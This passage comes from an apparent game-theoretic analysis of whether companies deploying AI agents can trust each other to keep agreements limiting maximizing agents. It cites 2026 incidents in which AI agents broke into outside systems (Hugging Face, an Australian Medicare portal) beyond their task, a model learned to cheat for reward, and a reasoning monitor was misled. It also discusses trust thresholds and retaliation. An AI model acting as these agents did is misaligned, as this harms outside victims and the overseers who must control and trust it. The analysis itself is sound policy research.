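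Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, then scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. These were real burdens, but Anthropic imposed nearly all of them on itself. The two victims it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions or complained.

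An Australian case is closer to ordinary commercial use, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that in mid-June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a government site blocked its access to some of the data. The agent then got into an old portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. The government believes the agent took no personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training, and emailed the government a month later at a general address for reporting security flaws.

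The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the intrusion unacceptable and raised it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have done better. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI will probably face no penalty.

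| Case | Who suffered the direct damage | What it cost the company running the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outage and loss of control of a cluster, June to July 2026 | OpenAI | Rebuilt systems and a research model taken out of use |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Part of the cost of paused training and extra monitoring |
| Cheating during training, February 2026 | Anthropic | Three days of training |
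| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests, January 2026 onwards | Outside organisations | Paused tests and training, long internal reviews |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australian government | An apology, a parliamentary hearing and the prospect of stricter law |

The Australian case also harmed OpenAI's competitors, making it an example of shared harm (s). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the intrusion. HeadTopics describes plans for mandatory safety standards, a new regulator and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. These would apply to the whole industry. At the Sydney hearing, an Anthropic manager had to explain that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites.

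The size of this shared cost is not yet known. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review only asks officials to consider reporting rules and creates no new duty by itself. As with any shared harm, the prospect of such rules restrains a deployer only if its own agent might be the one to provoke them.

### A finite goal without a limit on effort

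Most of the agents in these cases had goals they could fully meet, such as finding a flag or collecting figures on medicines. They lacked a limit on effort, scope and resources, which is the other half of what makes an agent bounded. The cases are therefore weaker evidence against maximizing agents, and for an agreement to use bounded ones, than they may first appear.

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Both findings suggest that agents went out of bounds when they had no acceptable way to give up, though neither comes from a clean experiment, since hard tasks also keep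 agents busy for longer.

The agents that already had their flags kept working to remove a doubt about the scorer, like the paperclip machine that never stops counting. Capping such an agent's goal does not help unless the agent is also allowed to stop while some doubt remains.

A bounded goal can make matters worse if the agent cannot reach it. Suppose the purchasing agent has to find 500 chairs at no more than 80 euros each, and the cheapest honest offer is 85. A maximizing agent told to get the lowest price can accept 85. An agent that counts anything above 80 as failure has a reason to keep looking for a trick. An agreement that only required a ceiling on every goal could therefore increase some of the dangers it was supposed to reduce. It would also have to require a limit on effort and a way for the agent to report that the task was impossible.

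People also made mistakes. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents' activity and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's instructions to its models contained false information about the internet connection and did not specify which systems were off limits.

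In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment and now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task.

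Part of the evidence comes from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points in the original transcripts and changed what they could see. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the environment was real, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack after seeing hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Telling an agent what is off limits may therefore work well with one model and badly with another, even when both come from the same company.

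Anthropic also built a simulated version of the kind of test in which its models had gone wrong, and this version had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

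Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of maximization. The company trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which it could earn a high reward by cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it tended to break out of its test environment and attack both outside systems and those of the company running it. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. In this experiment, a stronger drive for reward did make the model more dangerous to its deployer. But the training tasks were deliberately defective, and another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment cannot show how often a price-cutting agent would damage a furniture buyer's accounts.

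The quantity h is the difference between the harm from a maximizing agent and the harm from a properly bounded agent doing the same job. None of these tests measures that difference. If a bounded agent in the same badly configured environment would have done half the damage, only the other half is a reason to prefer the bounded agent.

### How an outsider's loss comes back

A deployer bears a loss its agent causes a supplier only if the supplier notices the loss and traces it to that agent. A court or regulator must then hold the deployer responsible, and the deployer must be able to pay. In the 2026 cases, at least one of these steps often failed.

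Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the authorities. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it announced it on 16 July. OpenAI realised its models were responsible four days later, after an alert about its own systems. After the two companies compared their findings, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record left it unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. OpenAI was also one of Hugging Face's customers, and a supplier may hesitate to sue a customer it wants to keep.

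Anthropic's case would have gone undetected if the company had not gone looking. This gives deployers a reason not to look, because reading their agents' logs and telling the victims exposes them to costs they might otherwise avoid. Australia's planned rules address this by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly. Better monitoring makes prompt reporting possible. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI had notified the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours because it now watches its models in real time.

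The rate at which accidents are traced to agents can greatly affect a deployer's choice. Suppose again that a maximizing agent earns a company an extra 100,000 euros a year, and that an accident costs the company 100,000 euros directly and its suppliers 2 million. If the suppliers trace the loss to the agent in 40 per cent of cases, and courts hold the company liable in half of those, the company compensates them after 20 per cent of accidents. An accident then costs the company an average of 500,000 euros, so the agent loses it money on average only if it raises the yearly probability of an accident by more than 20 percentage points. If a reporting duty raises the tracing rate to 90 per cent, the company pays after 45 per cent of accidents, and the threshold falls to 10 points.

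Limited liability weakens this effect. If the owners can lose no more than 400,000 euros, the thresholds are much higher:

| Share of accidents after which the company pays its suppliers | Threshold if the company can pay in full | Threshold if the owners can lose at most 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 62.5% |
| 45% | 10% | 43% |

A rule that makes harm easier to trace restrains a rich company more than it restrains a company that a serious accident would bankrupt. Small deployers with few assets could therefore be the hardest members to hold to an agreement, even if their agents are just as dangerous.

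Insurance can close this gap or widen it, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the law requires each deployer to insure its liability in full. If the insurer charges for the extra risk of a maximizing agent, the company pays for its suppliers' expected losses in advance, whatever its own assets. If 45 per cent of accidents lead to payment, the threshold returns to 10 per cent. If the insurer charges every deployer the same premium, the company bears only its direct loss of 100,000 and could have an accident every year without a net loss. If the insurer excludes losses caused by AI agents, the thresholds in the table still apply. An exclusion gives deployers more reason to take care than flat-rate cover does, but it leaves the victims of an insolvent company unpaid.

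To set premiums by risk, an insurer must know which agents are maximizing, and it may find that as hard to check as a competitor would. But a company that wouldn't show its agents' instructions to a rival might show them to an insurer that keeps them confidential, much as firms already let insurers inspect their premises.

Customers put less dependable pressure on companies. OpenAI reports that its July incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so its customers had little reason to leave. Buyers may even benefit from low prices when an agent pressures suppliers. They have more reason to object if the agent ignores their refund requests or leaks their data, and the company then loses business even if nobody sues.

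Penalties also tend to come late. Almost five months passed between the intrusion into the Medicare portal and the government's response, and it hoped to pass new laws in early 2027. By then, the manager who chose the agent may have moved to another job. Penalties that do reach the deployer still deter it after a rival has broken the agreement, as private liability does in Tan's model.

### What can be said about the size of h

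A developer that tests very persistent agents with their protections off clearly suffers some harm itself. OpenAI's agents damaged its systems and contributed to weeks of delay, and Anthropic lost training time to a model that had learned to cheat.

The sign is less certain for a company that runs a finished product. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack systems outside its task. Preliminary results from one kind of test showed that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers normally get. If a hundredfold reduction also applied to purchasing agents, a 20 per cent chance of an accident would fall to 0.2 per cent. With a loss of a million euros per accident, h would fall from 200,000 euros to 2,000, far below a competitive gain of 100,000. Two deployers that had been in an assurance game,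 or had needed no agreement, could then be in a prisoner's dilemma because their agents had become safer to run.

If these protections also keep the agent from harming suppliers, an agreement has less harm to prevent. Protections that cover only the deployer are bad news, because they lower h without reducing harm to third parties. For example, a company can lock its own accounts and customer records away from its purchasing agent while leaving the agent free to deceive suppliers.

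Protection is also fairly cheap for a deployer with a lot to gain. If a company spends 20,000 euros a year on computing for its agent, monitoring at OpenAI's rate adds 4,000 euros. Monitoring doesn't catch everything, though. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

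Accident rates are hard to estimate from the published cases. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But the review covered runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did, and in the break-ins the models were following instructions to attack a target. So a company whose agent places 50 orders a year cannot use this rate to predict its own accidents.

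The OpenAI incident also shows why it can be misleading to add up small risks as if they were independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were copying and encouraging one another. If ten purchasing agents share notes in the same way, accidents may be rare but involve all ten. The average loss could be the same as with ten separate agents, but a company with only 400,000 euros to lose would bear less of it, because a single large loss is more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

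The two companies' choices give a rough idea of how h compares with the loss from falling behind. Both paused some of their work for weeks without waiting for a rival to promise the same. To that extent they preferred pausing alone to continuing alongside their rivals, which conflicts with the claim that nobody will stop unilaterally. But the pauses were short and covered only part of each company's training. Neither company gave up persistent agents, and both resumed work with tighter controls, which suggests they expected the remaining harm to be smaller than the loss from using weaker agents.

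No one has yet measured both the gains from a maximizing agent and the losses from its accidents. In the Vending-Bench tests, Andon Labs measured what an agent earned in a simulated business, but the suppliers it deceived could not sue. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the delays that real incidents caused and the staff time and computing power they used up, but do not say what the same agents earned. A deployer's finance department could probably estimate the savings from a maximizing purchasing agent within a year. Estimating the losses from accidents would take longer, because the largest losses are rare and some victims may never find out who caused them.

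## Whether deployers would trust one another enough

Suppose a deployer would suffer enough harm from its own breach to make this an assurance game. Each deployer then does best by doing what the other does, so they could settle into both complying or both breaching. A deployer will comply only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to comply too, and the payoffs determine the minimum probability required.

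### How much trust the agreement needs

Let q be the probability, in a deployer's view, that its rival will comply. Keeping the agreement then has an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S, and breaking it has an expected payoff of qT + (1 − q)P. Keeping is at least as good when

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

The left side is what the deployer gains by keeping the agreement if the rival complies, and the right side is what it loses by keeping it if the rival does not. Solving for q gives the trust threshold:

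q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the illustrative model's assurance case, where own harm is 3.5, T is 9.5, R is 10, P is 4.5 and S is 4. R exceeds T by 0.5 and P exceeds S by 0.5, so q* is also 0.5, and a deployer should comply if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply.

In the model, q* equals (l − h − s)/(l − g), which is 4 − h with its numbers. If own harm, h, is 3.2, a deployer must be 80 per cent sure that its rival will comply, and if h is 3.8, it need be only 20 per cent sure. A modest error in estimating h can therefore decide whether a deployer complies.

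John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a comparison of this kind in their theory of how players choose between two stable outcomes. In their terms, mutual compliance is payoff dominant because both players prefer it to mutual breach. In a symmetric two-player game, it is also risk dominant if q* is below one half, which means that a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to comply or breach would comply. If q* is above one half, mutual breach is risk dominant. Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant outcome. Charness (2000) notes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that Harsanyi later changed his mind and relied on risk dominance alone.

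In the AI race modelled by Han and colleagues, unsafe conduct spread at a 70 per cent risk of setback even though mutual safety was stable. Risk dominance explains this odd result, because the trust threshold in that game is 82 per cent. Among other invented assurance games, the threshold is 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example and 80 per cent in Grace's safety-or-suicide race. Players in an assurance game may therefore need only a little trust or a great deal.

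More parties usually make the requirement stricter. Suppose ten deployers sign and one breach is enough to leave the rest with S. Each deployer then needs all nine others to comply. If they decide independently and each complies with probability r, all nine comply with probability r⁹, which reaches 50 per cent only when r is about 93 per cent. If r is 90 per cent, the probability that all nine comply is only 39 per cent.

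This calculation assumes something close to the worst case. If the payoffs change in proportion to the number of breaches, a deployer only has to expect half of the others to comply, however many there are. A real market is probably somewhere in between, since a furniture buyer that gets its chairs for 74 euros can take some of its competitors' orders but cannot fill them all. Deployers that follow the same news and buy from the same vendors may also comply or breach together, which would make all nine more likely to comply than the calculation implies.

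Group size has a similar effect in laboratory experiments with minimum-effort games, where everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Suppose each player chooses an effort of 1 or 7 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Everyone earns 7 if all choose 7 and 1 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 5. The trust threshold is 50 per cent, as in the deployer example, so in a group of fifteen each player needs each of the others to be 95 per cent reliable. In experiments from 1990 that Charness summarizes, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found that small fixed groups settled on the best outcome and large groups failed to reach it.

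### What a promise is worth

Deployers could try to build trust by promising each other to comply. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may be worthless even in an assurance game. In his example, each player gets 9 if both comply and 7 if neither does. If only one complies, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to break the agreement still does better if the other complies, getting 8 rather than 7, and will promise whatever makes that more likely. Since honest and dishonest players have the same reason to promise, Aumann concluded that an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

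The objection applies whenever T is greater than P, as it is for deployers. In the illustrative model, T exceeds P by g + s, because if its rival holds back, a deployer that runs a maximizing agent gains an edge and avoids the shared harm the rival's agent would have caused. A company that planned to cheat would therefore be glad to sign. The objection does not apply to the stag hunt in Skyrms's example, because a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever his companion does and so gains nothing by misleading him.

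Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that Aumann's conclusion depends on when the player decides. Aumann is right if a company chooses its agent before making a promise. If it promises first, the promise may affect its choice. A company that expects its rival to believe the promise also expects the rival to comply, so in an assurance game its best reply is to comply too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company has no such reason to keep its promise, even if the rival believes it.

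Two sets of experiments tested the argument and got different results. For *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who each played ten rounds against ten different opponents. In the sessions with messages, before each round both players typed what they intended to do. Charness had 252 people, nearly all undergraduates in Barcelona, play ten rounds with changing partners. Where he allowed messages, one player in each pair wrote an intention on a slip of paper, and the other read it.

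| Game | Trust threshold | Both cooperate, without messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, T equal to P | 80% | 2% | 70% |
| Manchester, T above P | 87.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Barcelona, three stag hunts with T above P | 67% to 87.5% | 13% to 21% | 84% to 88% |
| Barcelona, prisoner's dilemma | None | Not tested | 2% |

Without messages, players in both cities mostly ended up making the safe choice, which was risk dominant in every stag hunt. The Manchester results with messages support Aumann. After both players had announced that they would cooperate, more than 96 per cent of choices were cooperative when T equalled P, but fewer than half were when T was greater. With the higher T, messages also raised the share of rounds in which only one player cooperated from 27 to 47 per cent, because promises persuaded some people to cooperate with partners who then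 did not.

The Barcelona results support Farrell. Senders promised to cooperate 95 per cent of the time, and both players then cooperated in 282 of 315 cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders made the same promise but only 12 per cent of those kept it, so the cooperation was not simply a habit of keeping promises. When Charness made senders choose their action before writing the message, the outcomes were much closer to those without messages.

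A larger reward for deceiving a partner in Manchester does not seem to explain the difference. A cheat gains T − P from the other's cooperation. As a share of R − S, that gain is 20 per cent in the Manchester game and between 11 and 25 per cent in the three Barcelona games. The procedures also differed, since only one player sent a message in Barcelona and both did in Manchester, but no experiment here isolates the effect of that difference.

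For the two deployers in the assurance case, the same measure is 83 per cent, far higher than in any of these experiments. A deployer that breaks the agreement depends heavily on the other's restraint for its profit, so the Barcelona results may be too encouraging. A trade body could at least apply the finding about timing by collecting promises before its members buy and configure their agents, because a company that signs after running a maximizing agent for a year has probably already made its decision.

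Promises can do harm if the deployers are in a game of chicken, where the best reply to a rival that complies is to break the agreement. *GT-HarmBench* includes a test in which language models exchange non-binding messages before playing such games. The models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games that ended in a mutual crash rose from 6 to 26 per cent.

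### When deployers disagree about the danger

A deployer whose own harm is 1 is enough to undo an agreement with one whose own harm is 3.5, and a mistaken belief can do the same. Suppose own harm is 3.5 for both companies, but one believes it is only 1. This confident company breaks the agreement, and its cautious rival, which has the right figure, breaks it too if it knows of the mistake. Both then end with 4.5, although the confident company expected at least 7.

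The cautious company will also break the agreement if it doesn't know what its rival believes but thinks there is more than an even chance that the rival has the low estimate. If there are ten signatories and one breach spoils the agreement, much less doubt about each rival is enough. If each of the nine others has an 8 per cent chance of underestimating the danger in this way, the chance that none of them does is only 47 per cent.

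Even if each breach does only proportional damage, one overconfident member can bring down an agreement whose other members all expect enough harm to make mutual compliance worthwhile. Consider five companies with different estimates of their own harm:

| Company | Own harm it expects | Share of the others that must comply | Largest share that still could |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No share is enough | 100% |
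| B | 3.1 | 90% | 75% |
| C | 3.3 | 70% | 50% |
| D | 3.5 | 50% | 25% |
| E | 3.7 | 30% | 0% |

Company A breaks the agreement whatever the others do, so at most three of B's four partners, or 75 per cent, will comply. B needs 90 per cent, so it breaks the agreement too, and C, D and E follow in turn. If someone persuaded A that its own harm was 3.1, all five could comply, because none would need more than full compliance from the other four. Pooled accident records might persuade A. Or they might show that A had been right about the harm, in which case the companies would know they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

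### People in a simulated AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited adults through the online platform Prolific for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, paired players simultaneously chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

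The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group.

Players also earned points in each round. They got 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, in which both players earn more if both are unsafe. Over the whole race, the risk of a setback can reverse this. Two players who are always safe expect 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. Two who are always unsafe expect 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. This is less than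 59 when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent, and the players then face a dilemma.

If each player has to be always safe or always unsafe, the dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma up to a maximum risk of 51.5 per cent and an assurance game from there to 92.1 per cent. The three groups compare as follows:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices after round one |
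|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions, and both failed. They predicted that people would make safer choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. They also predicted that people's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. After seeing how participants behaved, they added a 10 per cent group, which made significantly more unsafe choices than either of the others.

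The simple assurance game does not describe what the participants faced, because they could mix safe and unsafe moves. Against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe round gives a player a lead of half a step and the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that round carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises the expected score from 59 to 99 points. Always being safe is therefore a poor strategy against a flexible rival. The trust threshold falls from 68 to 3 per cent between the two groups without any effect on behaviour, but this null result is weaker evidence against the threshold than it first seems.

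The experiment's positive findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after the registered predictions had failed. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. In one of their main models, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

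The evidence is weaker for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just made safe choices, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant only if the model included each participant's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the results show associations between moves and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

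If deployers respond to one another in the same way, one visible breach could set off others. But people also copy their opponent's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so we cannot tell from this pattern which game the participants thought they were playing.

### Language models in the same race

Deployers may increasingly leave such choices to software. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race with seven language models, each playing a copy of itself, and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models.

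Models also differed in what their choices depended on. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was of people's, but it was a weak predictor of GPT-5-nano's. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high.

Instructions mattered more than any of this. Pham and colleagues told a model about its company executive's attitude to risk, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Deployers therefore have weak grounds to trust a competitor if they know which model it runs but not what instructions it gives that model.

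Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and it is not clear how well the models understood the race. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. They did not run the same check on the seven models they compared.

Models do not reliably cooperate more when the payoffs favour it. *GT-HarmBench* tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 317 stag hunts. On average, they chose the cooperative action 57 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation is never a player's best reply, but in only 70 per cent of the stag hunts.

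### From students to firms

These experiments can show what a change in the rules does when everything else stays the same. Charness and Clark and colleagues had students and volunteers play the same game with and without promises, a comparison no one could make in a real furniture market. Their results are good evidence that promises can change behaviour in an assurance game but do not always do so.

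The percentages do not carry over to companies. In the riskiest Barcelona game, a player who trusted the wrong partner lost 70 pesetas, about 47 US cents. In the race experiment, participants could earn at most 7 pounds for 20 minutes. A company that risks losing its main customers has reason to be more careful, and it can have lawyers draft an agreement and auditors check it. It also knows who its competitors are and will deal with them again, whereas participants in all three experiments were anonymous to each other.

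Other differences make trust harder for companies. The experimenters told every participant what each combination of choices would pay, so nobody had to guess how much a rival expected to be harmed by its own unsafe choices. The race also put all the risk of a setback on the player who had been unsafe. If a purchasing agent mainly harms suppliers, the company using it may fear it less than the participants had reason to fear their own unsafe moves.

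Participants in the race also saw their opponent's move, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. A deployer cannot copy a competitor's last move if it has not seen it, and a competitor's low prices could come from a maximizing agent or from a good buyer. Until the deployer can detect a breach, it has to rely on its own estimate of q, and a competitor's success may lower that estimate even if the competitor has kept to the agreement.

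## How repeated play and reputation change the answer

Deployers in the same market face each other again every month or quarter, so a deployer that breaches the agreement may lose more later than it gains now if its rival responds by running a maximizing agent too. Restraint can therefore be stable even if each period, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma.

### What repetition does to the payoffs

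In the first case of the illustrative deployer model, own harm is 1 and T, R, P and S are 12, 10, 7 and 4. Deployers that met only once would both break the agreement. Suppose instead that they meet indefinitely, and that each keeps the agreement until the other breaks it and then runs a maximizing agent for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A deployer that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first period, when it earns 12 instead of 10, and loses 3 in every later period, when it earns 7 instead of 10. With a discount factor of δ, all the later periods together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the first. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which means

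δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2/5 = 0.4.

At δ = 0.8, an income of 1 per period is worth 5 in total. If each deployer chooses once and for all between grim trigger and always breaking the agreement, it can expect these totals:

| Deployer's strategy | Rival keeps until the other breaks | Rival always breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep until the other breaks | 50 | 32 |
| Always break | 40 | 35 |

These are the payoffs of an assurance game. The trust threshold is 3/13, so a deployer should start by keeping the agreement if it sees at least a 23 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

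Skyrms finds this argument in Thomas Hobbes's reply to the Foole, a character in *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he gains by it. Hobbes answers that nobody who understood what such a man was doing would let him join a society again. In Skyrms's example, the payoffs for one round are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there is a 60 per cent chance of another round each time. Each player can then expect a total of 7.5 if both start by cooperating and 5 if neither does. If only one does, that player can expect 4 and the other 7. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only for a player who is at least 67 per cent sure that the other will cooperate too. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a stag hunt without solving it, because the Foole is still right to break his word if he lives among people who would break theirs.

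The more weight a deployer gives to future payoffs, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will reciprocate before restraint is worthwhile. In the deployer example, the minimum probability is 75 per cent when the discount factor δ is 0.5, 50 per cent when it is 0.625 and 11 per cent when it is 0.9. A deployer that trusts a rival that doesn't reciprocate loses 3 only once, because it stops trusting after the first period, while the benefit of mutual restraint grows with δ.

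The two-by-two table leaves out disputes over what the agreement requires. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many efficient equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other. If two players use grim trigger to enforce incompatible demands, they can end up defecting forever. For example, one deployer might think the agreement covers any helper agents a purchasing agent starts, while the other thinks it covers only the purchasing agent. Permanent retaliation could then begin even though each deployer is keeping the agreement as it understands it.

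### How long a breach stays hidden

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that the rival notices a breach in time to respond in the next period. If it needs k periods, the deployer that broke the agreement earns T for k periods before its income falls to P. The condition for restraint then becomes

δᵏ ≥ 0.4.

The left side is today's value of one euro earned when retaliation begins. If the lag is six periods, δ has to be about 0.86.

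A lag also makes it more dangerous to trust the wrong rival, because the deployer that keeps the agreement earns S until it finds out. At δ = 0.8, the totals change as follows:

| Detection lag in periods | T | R | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 50 | 35 | 32.0 | 23% |
| 2 | 44.0 | 50 | 35 | 29.6 | 47% |
| 3 | 47.2 | 50 | 35 | 27.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 49.8 | 50 | 35 | 26.1 | 97% |
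| 5 | 51.8 | 50 | 35 | 24.9 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |

So an agreement can become unworkable in practice while it is still an equilibrium. With a lag of four periods, restraint is stable among deployers that are certain of each other, but almost any doubt prevents it. In Fudenberg and Koh's race between firms, pacing similarly survives only if hidden advances are discovered soon enough.

The calendar time this allows depends on who is deciding. A company with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would be deterred even by retaliation that came more than eight years later. A manager who has an even chance of leaving each year, and cares only about results until then, has a yearly discount factor of at most 0.5, so retaliation would have to come within about sixteen months to be a deterrent. OpenAI took about two months to discover its own agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal,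 and a competitor with no access to the logs would normally take longer.

Detection may also depend on luck, for instance if an employee changes jobs and talks. If a continuing breach has a fixed chance of coming to light in each period, then at δ = 0.8 a chance of one in six is enough to make restraint an equilibrium. If the chance is zero, restraint is not an equilibrium, however patient the parties are.

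### Contests that one side can win

The discount factor includes the chance that the contest continues. If a deployer values next period's money at 95 per cent of this period's, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the market disappears before then, δ is 0.76, which is still well above 0.4.

The danger is greater if a deployer that breaks the agreement might drive its rival out of business before the rival can respond. Suppose the deployer would then earn 15 per period. At δ = 0.8, breaking the agreement is profitable if the chance of eliminating the rival is above 31 per cent. Greater patience raises this threshold only a little, because a patient deployer also gives more weight to the years without a competitor. For a deployer that values the future almost as much as the present, the threshold is 37.5 per cent.

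This helps explain why repetition does less for cooperation in models of AI races. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a follow-up to their first race model, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) report that a winner-takes-all race becomes no safer when they add players who start safe and then copy their rival's last move, although such players help in most models of repeated cooperation. In a race for one large prize, a player that copies an unsafe move may already be too far behind for copying to help. Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model of two rival states. These results apply to deployers that bid for new orders every month only if one can take enough orders to put the other out of business.

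### Punishing with a maximizing agent

In these examples, a deployer punishes a breach by running a maximizing agent itself. With payoffs of 12, 10, 7 and 4, this threat is credible, because a deployer whose rival has broken the agreement earns 7 by doing the same and only 4 by holding back. In the chicken version of the model, where the payoffs are 10.5, 10, 4.5 and 5, retaliating lowers the deployer's payoff from 5 to 4.5 in every period, so the rival may reasonably doubt that the deployer would keep retaliating for long.

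Suppliers would probably prefer that nobody retaliated, because they face one maximizing agent after a breach and two after retaliation. If the agreement was mainly meant to protect third parties, parties using grim trigger enforce it by threatening to harm those same people, and after a single breach they carry out the threat forever.

Han and colleagues consider other punishments, such as reporting misconduct to authorities and the media or refusing to work with the offender. In their model, a safe player can slow a rival that has been unsafe, but also slows itself. If the punishment is severe enough to bring both to a standstill, safe conduct gains the advantage at every level of risk where players would otherwise choose unsafe development against their common interest, because the unsafe player can no longer win the prize. But punishment can also hold back development when taking the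 risk would have been better for the players overall. Han and colleagues find that rewards for safe players avoid this problem and in several scenarios speed up development while keeping it safe.

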